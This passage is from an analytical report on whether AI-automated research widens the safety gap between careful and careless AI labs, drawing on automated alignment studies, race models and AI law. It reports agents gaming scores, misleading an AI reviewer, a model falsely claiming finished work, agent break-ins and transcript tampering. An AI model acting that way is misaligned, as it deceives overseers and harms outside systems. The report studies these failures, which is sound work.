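By 10 October, Willison's log included break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but none by models from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. The log is one programmer's blog, and he could easily have missed a disclosure, especially one in Chinese.

If these companies have disclosed nothing, it may be because their models aren't good enough at hacking to cause such an incident, or because they run few tests in which one could happen. They may have had incidents without noticing, as Anthropic did for about six months. Or they may know of incidents and have kept quiet, as Google did for about seven weeks. At the start of September, Google had disclosed no more than xAI had.

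How much we can learn from a lab's silence depends on how likely we would be to hear about an incident. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a lab's models have broken into a real system. If we would hear about only 20% of such cases, hearing nothing lowers our estimate to 44%. If we would hear about 80%, it lowers our estimate to 17%. Silence is therefore more reassuring from a lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds. We know too little about xAI and the Chinese developers to find their silence very reassuring.

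Outsiders may be able to learn more without the companies' help. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced an agreement to test xAI's most powerful models before public release, although Fortune (2026) reports that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so independent researchers can give them the same hacking tests as rival American models. Such tests would show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer contains its own agents or would notice if they got out.

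## Does automation speed up safety research as much as capability research?

Anthropic froze its training environments because vetting had fallen behind production. Across research as a whole, AI may similarly speed up capability research, which makes models better at tasks, more than safety research, which tries to make them behave well and to detect when they don't. That would be bad at any lab, but it would widen the gap between labs only if safety research kept up better at some labs than at others.

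### Why the order of discoveries matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that society should try to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it, an approach he called differential technological development. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend bringing forward defences, safety measures and safer substitutes, as governments have done with low-emission technologies. This works only if someone can foresee which technologies are dangerous and change when they arrive. The researchers conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that changing the order in which technologies arrive can still help after a harmful one has spread.

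In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related philosophy called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It favours technologies that make defence easier than attack without concentrating power, such as air filters that slow pandemics and software that is hard to hack. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he responds to the criticism he found most compelling. People who work on AI safety had argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so society must also slow down the dangerous work. He proposes making people legally liable for harm and, if that isn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

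AI companies now use this language too. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* notes that OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme is meant to "advance defensive acceleration in biology". But automation could also change the order of discoveries without anyone choosing to. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues give the example that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they could keep pace.

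Safety research at AI labs, like capability research, is mostly digital. People who expect it to fall behind usually argue that its results are harder to measure.

### The argument from measurement

The argument has three steps:

1. Automation speeds up research most where success is quick and cheap to measure.
2. Gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety.
3. Automation will therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

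The first step is plausible because an agent can try hundreds of ideas in a few days only if it doesn't have to wait for a person to judge each one. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on automatic feedback, with models making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, defend the second step in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful if it had a real chance to, but they can't safely give a dangerous model that chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments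 on weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict what the dangerous model would do. Chan and colleagues add in their paper on metrics that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

This is a difference in degree. Many safety problems have public benchmarks, and some capability work is hard to measure, such as deciding which research direction deserves a year of effort. Some research also counts as both safety and capability work. For example, a better way to train a model on unreliable labels could make it safer or just more capable.

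The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else holds capability research back more. Suppose capability researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, and AI makes the other half of their work eight times faster. Their research then goes about 1.8 times as fast. Suppose safety researchers run smaller experiments and spend only a fifth of their time waiting. If AI also makes the rest of their work eight times faster, their research goes 3.3 times as fast and gains on capability research. But if half of the rest is judgement that AI can't speed up, their research goes only 1.5 times as fast and falls behind.

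These shares are invented, and the real ones could favour either safety or capability research. As of March 2026, Chan and colleagues thought it was unclear whether AI had raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. The evidence is better on whether AI can do safety research at all.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

The main test so far is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open safety research problem of how people can supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the people and a strong model in place of the smarter AI.

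In this experiment, the weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and it made many mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train the strong model using those flawed judgements. They had no access to the correct answers. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score if trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

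Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total, which cost about $18,000.

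The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the time the agents had. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they partly tuned their methods to the test.

#### How the agents cheated

Agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of math problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and instructed the strong model to pick it, ignoring the weak model. On coding problems, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, an agent ran the program instead. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

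The researchers disqualified results when they detected cheating. They hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed the test to prevent them, the agents found new ones. A measurable goal therefore still requires care, because someone has to check that a high score reflects real progress. A lab that skipped this check could believe it had solved a safety problem when it hadn't.

#### Did the methods work elsewhere?

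Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested two of the agents' best methods on new kinds of problems. The first scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems. It raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a commercial model. They suspect that they set up the trial badly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop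 them.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI can speed up the search for safety methods when the goal is measurable, but weak evidence that this makes commercial models safer. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat.

### Ten safety problems with ready-made tests

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered a much wider range of problems in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for better ways to train a small model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge,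 mathematics or following instructions.

The agents improved behaviour on all ten problems. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then tested the retrained models with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every problem.

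For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

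The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. But in eight, agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plans. The detector might have missed subtler cases.

The most relevant result for AI labs is a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's score on Petri audits to 65%. The released version, which had all of Anthropic's usual alignment training, scored 72%. This trial went much better than the failed one on Sonnet 4, but the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit used to measure the final result. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would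 last through further reinforcement learning.

These results weaken the second step of the measurement argument, because a good deal of safety research is easy to score. But the most worrying failures may not have benchmarks. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for example, missed the recklessness behind its models' break-ins. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has built a test for a failure. They add that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer than the half-hour training runs in their study. They think safety may therefore improve more slowly than capability, even if both speed up.

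### Safety research that looks right but isn't

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about whether people can trust the safety research AI produces than about how much it produces. Before a lab uses a new model, it has to combine many findings into one judgement about whether the model is safe. They argue that automation could make the lab confident in a wrong judgement, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

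This is partly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

The findings may also all miss the same problems, as AI code reviewers can, because copies of the same model produced them. Five tests that each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model would all pass it about 0.03% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they all have the same flaw.

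In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a lab can't rely on this with a dangerous model, because it may discover its mistake only when the model does serious harm. That is a strong reason for caution with very capable systems, but it applies less to everyday faults such as flattery, which a lab can find and fix after release.

The argument is mostly theoretical, though the paper does cite some evidence that models misreport their work. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, the model falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples. Agents would probably do this less often on research tasks that have a solution. People can still check a lot of what agents produce. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them.

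If Bowkis and colleagues are right, automated safety research could widen the harm gap while seeming to close it. A careless lab could produce hundreds of reassuring results with little effort and treat them as proof that its model was safe. A careful lab with the same agents would spend time checking the results for errors and shared assumptions.

### How each lab spends its extra labour

Even if AI sped up safety and capability research equally, labs could differ widely in how much of the speedup they used for safety. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, and the careful lab assigns 200 to safety while the careless lab assigns 20. AI then gives each lab the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If neither lab changes the share it assigns to safety, they will have the equivalent of 2,000 and 200 safety researchers. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the difference has grown from 180 to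 1,800.

The difference in safety itself would probably grow less, because the first researchers tend to solve the easiest problems and later ones may repeat each other's work. For example, if progress rose with the square root of the workforce, ten times as many researchers would make only about 3.2 times as much progress, and the difference between the labs would grow by the same factor.

The difference can even shrink if the number of problems to solve is limited. The table uses an assumed formula for the share of problems a lab has solved: S / (S + 200), where S is the lab's safety workforce.

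| Total workforce at each lab | Safety workforce (careful, careless) | Problems solved (careful, careless) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200, 20 | 50%, 9% | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 2,000, 200 | 91%, 50% | 41 points |
| 100,000 | 20,000, 2,000 | 99%, 91% | 8 points |

In the last row, even 2% of the workforce is enough to solve most of the problems. A workforce of that size may be realistic. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least a million such researchers.

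But the careless lab still has 9% of its problems unsolved, compared with 1% at the careful lab. The ratio has grown from less than 2 to 1 at the start to about 9 to 1. If a single unsolved problem could cause a catastrophe, this ratio might matter more than the shrinking difference.

The table also assumes that the problems stay the same while the models improve. But the careless lab puts 98% of its growing workforce into capability research, which is likely to create new problems. If the 200 in the formula grew tenfold each time the workforce did, the labs would stay at 50% and 9%.

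Experiments with AI researchers provide some evidence of diminishing returns. When Wen and colleagues didn't give their nine agents different starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. Their best score was a little under three times the human score, compared with more than four times when each agent had its own direction. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. Adding more copies of one model may therefore help less than adding the same number of people with different backgrounds. A lab can reduce this problem if someone decides to assign agents to different approaches.

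The split between safety and capability research can also change. A lab might put more into safety once agents make it cheap, or less if it sees more profit in capability. To track these changes, outsiders would need to know how each lab divides its staff and computing power. Computing power will matter more as agents take over the work, since a lab could keep 20% of its employees on safety while giving nearly all of its agents other tasks. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers start by estimating headcount and the use of computing power from public sources.

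### Borrowing another lab's methods

A careless lab doesn't have to do its own safety research if it can use someone else's. Suppose a careful lab develops 50 useful safety methods and publishes 40 of them, while a careless lab develops 5 different ones. If the careless lab adopts all 40, it has 45 methods and is only 5 behind. If it adopts 4, it has 9 and is 41 behind. How much sharing narrows the gap depends on how much careful labs publish and how much of it careless labs adopt.

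Labs build on each other's safety research. OpenAI researchers introduced the weak-to-strong problem in 2023, and the Anthropic experiment started from their method. The code from both studies with AI researchers is public, and anyone can use Petri.

The methods also seem to work on other companies' models. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on open models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. In a further week-long experiment, their agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour at the same time in larger models from Alibaba and Z.ai. Neither company has published a safety framework. The experiment shows that they could benefit from such methods, but not that they have adopted any.

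Automation should make it easier for labs to borrow published safety research. In each of the main runs in Chen and colleagues' study, some agents first reviewed published research, and others then built on what they found. When the researchers removed this review, the agents closed 21% of the gap to perfect behaviour instead of 29%. That was a single run, so the true effect could be quite different, but the result suggests that a lab's agents can use published safety research even if its staff never read it.

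The cost is also low. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960, plus the chips for training. This is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, so a lab that doesn't use these methods probably has reasons other than cost. It might not want to delay a release, or it might not have looked for the problem.

A lab that borrows a method still has to test it. In the Sonnet 4 trial, a technique that had worked well on small models had no measurable effect on a large one. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can reinforce the model's existing bad tendencies. A careful lab would be more likely to notice this, so the same published method could help it and hurt a careless lab.

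Published tools can also speed up capability research. The software that lets agents improve a model's score on a deception test could, with some changes, help them improve its score on a coding test. A careless lab might use it only to improve coding scores.

The best evidence of spillover would be a record of which labs run tools such as Petri before they release a model, what problems they find and whether they fix them. Downloading a tool takes little effort, but fixing the problems it reveals can delay a release.

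## Does faster research reward the lab that skips checks?

A lab that tests its models and fixes the problems it finds takes longer to produce each new model. If AI speeds up research but not testing, testing takes up a growing share of the time between models, and a lab gains more by skipping it.

### When testing becomes the slow step

Suppose a careful lab spends eight weeks on research and two on testing for each new version of its model, while a careless lab spends eight weeks on research and half a week on testing. The careful lab takes 10 weeks per version and the careless lab 8.5, so the careless lab is about 1.2 times as fast. AI then makes research eight times faster but doesn't speed up testing. The careful lab now takes 3 weeks and the careless lab 1.5, so the careless lab is twice as fast, although both test as much as before.

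The general formula is:

careless lab's speed advantage = (research time + careful lab's testing time) ÷ (research time + careless lab's testing time)

As research time shrinks towards zero, the advantage approaches the ratio of the two testing times, which is 4 in this example. The result depends heavily on what else AI speeds up.

| What changes | Careful lab's cycle | Careless lab's cycle | Careless lab's advantage |
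|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 weeks | 8.5 weeks | 1.2 times |
| Research 8 times faster | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 2 times |
| Research 8 times faster, testing 4 times | 1.5 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Research and testing both 8 times faster | 1.25 weeks | 1.06 weeks | 1.2 times |
| Research 8 times faster, but each version also needs 12 weeks of training | 15 weeks | 13.5 weeks | 1.1 times |

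AI can already run many tests with tools like Petri. Other checks are harder to speed up, such as METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic or tests that require a model to work on its own for days. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more, which would make a few weeks of testing a minor delay. But labs can also use post-training to improve an existing model repeatedly, in shorter cycles.

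The careful lab can save time by testing one version while it works on the next. Before automation, this would remove the careless lab's advantage, because both labs would finish a version every eight weeks. After automation, the careful lab's tests would take longer than its research, so it would finish a version every two weeks, while the careless lab would finish one every week. The careful lab would also be building each version on one it hadn't finished testing.

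#### What if skipped tests cause rework?

So far, the example leaves out the time needed to fix mistakes. Suppose one in four of the careless lab's versions has a flaw that takes eight weeks of research to repair, while the careful lab catches these flaws early enough to avoid the repairs. Repairs add an average of two weeks to each of the careless lab's versions. Before automation, the careless lab therefore takes 10.5 weeks per version, slightly longer than the careful lab.

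If AI speeds up repairs as much as other research, repairs add only a quarter of a week. The careless lab then takes 1.75 weeks and the careful lab takes 3, so skipping tests, which used to slow a lab down, now saves time. If repairs don't speed up, perhaps because they need another long training run, the careless lab takes 3.5 weeks and the careful lab still finishes first.

The best teams in DORA's survey were both fast and stable, perhaps partly because they spent less time on rework. But the wish to avoid rework gives a lab no reason to prevent damage that falls on others.

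### A model of the race

The example takes each lab's testing time as given, but competition may affect how much a lab chooses to test. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, which the model sets at random. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
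- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

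The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins and chooses:

leader's safety level = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it would have to cut its safety level to about 0.3, which would give it the same expected payoff, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

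The table gives the probability of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in most cases, as does more enmity between them. Disaster is less likely when skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about how capable any of them are, including themselves. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks.

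All the teams in this model have the same values, so any difference in care comes from their capabilities. A team that is further ahead can be more careful and still win. The effect of automation therefore depends on whether it narrows the gap in capability between teams. If every lab can run equally good AI researchers, skill will matter less and skipping checks could decide the race. If automation multiplies the best lab's advantages, that lab will be able to take more care.

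### What later models change

Some of these results don't hold in other models. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that a race is usually less risky when all sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, although those who learn they are close cut safety drastically. Publishing how far each lab has automated its research could therefore make a race safer when one lab is clearly ahead and more dangerous when the labs are close.

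*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets players differ in how much they care about winning. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions. Being more careful than a rival therefore makes no one safer and reduces a player's chance of winning. In every equilibrium with fixed choices, all the players choose the same restrictions, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible. The practice gap disappears because the careful players lower their standards.

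This result assumes that a catastrophe would affect every lab and that the least careful lab determines the risk. But a lab has a reason to keep checks that prevent its own everyday failures, such as crashed training runs or lawsuits, whatever its rivals do. Polborn also finds that two competitors are usually more dangerous than many, because a small relaxation of safety is less likely to decide who wins when there are many. That contradicts the earlier model, so theory doesn't settle whether merging labs would make the race safer.

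*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves without government intervention. A leader may run ahead to a certain point, then pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

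In this model, automated research could make restraint easier to sustain by speeding up safety progress. It could also make restraint harder if firms can hide their capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Labs have this opportunity when they use their best models internally for months before release.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also provide a little experimental evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of people played a racing game. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a safe move advances a player by 1 step at a cost, while an unsafe move advances them by 1.5 steps but raises their risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader gets the prize. Players chose unsafe moves more often when they were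 behind. The researchers also expected the level of risk to affect players' choices, but their data didn't support this.

The result suggests that a careful lab could become less careful once a careless one overtakes it, although it comes from people playing a short game, and companies have boards, engineers and months to think. If that happened, the gap in speed between the labs would widen first, and then the gap in how carefully they work would narrow.

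### Does optional safety research slow only the cautious?

An argument from the effective altruism community extends this worry to safety research itself. It has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve their AI faster.
2. Cautious labs develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, cautious labs adopt more of the safeguards that safety researchers recommend.

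If all four are true, every new safeguard slows the cautious labs, a reckless lab takes the lead, and its lead grows. Without regulation, the leading lab could end up being more reckless than if no one had done safety research.

The claim that caution slows labs down is the weakest of the four. In the testing example, it is true only if rework is rare or quick. Anthropic has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, over a period that includes the month when it froze its training environments. This shows that a lab can check more than most of its rivals and still speed up, though Anthropic might have gone faster still without the freeze.

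The claim that reckless labs are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe is more plausible, at least if their models are equally capable. The argument relies on the claims about speed because it includes the prediction that the reckless lab's models will become more capable.

Only five of the nine companies in the index publish a safety framework, which is some evidence that labs adopt safeguards unevenly. But the consequences depend on what the safety research produces. Suppose researchers invent a test that adds a week to the careful lab's 3-week cycle, and the careless lab ignores it. The careless lab's advantage grows from 2 times to 2.7 times. If researchers instead halve the time the careful lab's existing tests take, its cycle falls to 2 weeks and the careless lab's advantage shrinks to 1.3 times, even if the careless lab never uses the faster method.

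So the argument is a good reason to worry about safety research that only adds steps. It is a poor objection to research that reduces the effort of checking, which includes much of the work on automated auditing.

### Does a lead compound?

The remaining premise is that capable labs increase their lead. This would happen if each improvement in AI sped up the search for the next one by more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slowed it down.

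Chan and colleagues explain that once AI does all of the research, the pace of progress depends on a number economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and slows if it is below 1, as the remaining ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

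Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to work out how fast progress could accelerate. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so the fifth would take about 1.5 months.

This makes a lead a bigger advantage even if its length in months stays the same. If software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, a lab that is three months ahead has software about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. If it doubles every 1.5 months, the same lead makes the software four times as good. Skipping tests to gain three months would therefore help a careless lab much more late in the process than early on.

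These calculations describe a situation that no lab is in yet, since people still supervise or do most of the work. The estimates of *r* may also be too high. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on more chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which could bias the result either way.

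#### The compute bottleneck

A stronger objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that better software alone couldn't sustain an explosion if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether it does. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers can already use them to predict some large-scale results.

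If chips are the bottleneck, the lab with the most chips will tend to lead, whatever its testing habits. Skipping tests would then help mainly by freeing chips, and the gain may be small. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power it gets. Under these assumptions, a lab that moved all its safety computing power to capability research would speed that research up by only about 5%.

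#### How quickly followers catch up

Chan and colleagues also cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Such a short lag suggests that leads had not compounded strongly by then, because followers would have fallen further and further behind.

However, the estimate can't include unreleased models that labs use for their own research, so the real lag may be longer. A four-month lag also represents more progress when the leaders are moving faster. Four months is almost one doubling at the pace of software progress that Chan and colleagues assume for today.

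### Can a careful leader spend its lead on safety?

If a careful lab is in front, it can use some of its lead for testing and stay in front. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model does this, as does the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model when it pauses. A growing speed gap could therefore make the world safer, as long as the careful lab was ahead.

But a lead lasts less time when research is fast. Suppose the careful lab in the testing example is 17 weeks, or about four months, ahead of the careless one. Before automation, the careful lab loses 1.5 weeks of its lead on every 10-week version, so the careless lab catches up in about 113 weeks. After automation, with the same testing habits, the careful lab still loses 1.5 weeks per version, but each version takes only 3 weeks, so the careless lab catches up in 34 weeks, less than a third of the time.

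The leading lab would also need to know when to pause for testing. If it used up its whole lead on one long test early on, it would have no time left for testing when its models became more dangerous. It also might not know how far ahead it was, because its rivals may not have released their best models.

Several leading developers now say they would like to go slower. Fudenberg and Koh note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", but that many people at the labs think they can't safely slow the race on their own.

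Gan's model roughly estimates what one lab could achieve by slowing down. In the model, three labs race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopts the same slow pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. One lab slowing down alone therefore achieves about 27% of what the rule would.

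Gan's model is less pessimistic than Polborn's, because the rivals slow down a little instead of causing the careful lab to drop to their level of caution. Its exact numbers deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the assumed risk. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

### What could set a floor under the careless?

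A rule that applied to every lab would remove much of the reward for skipping checks. If the careless lab also had to test for two weeks, both labs would take three weeks per version and neither would gain from skipping checks. Existing laws mostly require companies to describe, report and follow their own procedures, and don't set a minimum like this.

| Measure | Does it reach internal research? | Likely effect on the least careful labs |
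|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Partly | They must publish a framework and follow it, but they write it themselves |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Partly | Similar, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Depends on what the audits cover | Auditors could expose broken promises |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | Disputed | Large fines, and possible loss of the European market |
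| US pre-release access | No | Small, because it is voluntary |
| Lawsuits and investigations | Yes, if the research harms outsiders | Visible accidents become more expensive |

#### State laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework, and explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

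These duties cover internal research in principle, but they have gaps. A company must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define that word. The law also has no mechanism for verifying what companies report. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than the smallest company that counts as a large developer earns in a day.

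Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and so materially increase catastrophic risk. A break-in that only exposes data may not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because Chan and colleagues say the agents tried to tamper with their transcripts, which might count as deception.

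According to Kwon and Casper, New York's law imposes similar duties for internal use and leaves the same word undefined. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and makes large developers register, so the state knows whom to watch. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Neither law adds much work for a lab that already publishes a detailed framework. California lets companies meet its transparency report rules with the documents they already publish with new models. The laws could raise minimum standards slightly by making it illegal for a covered developer to publish nothing or ignore its own promises. But a careless lab can still comply by publishing a weak framework, and foreign developers may fall below the thresholds or be hard to pursue.

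Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could narrow the gap between labs' practices if auditors look at how staff review AI-written research. If they check only whether a company follows its own framework, a lab with low standards could pass more easily than one with demanding standards. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher in the year the audits begin, so much of the change that auditors would need to examine may already have happened.

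#### The European Union

European regulators have more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which could outweigh the gain from skipping a few weeks of tests.

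It is less clear whether the rules cover internal research. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research. Some lawyers think a research exemption applies to the tests behind the 2026 break-ins, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Companies also decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, which is a serious weakness if a lab updates its internal models every week or two.

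The Commission may soon answer this question officially. In December 2026, Reuters described a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

#### Federal access and the White House accord

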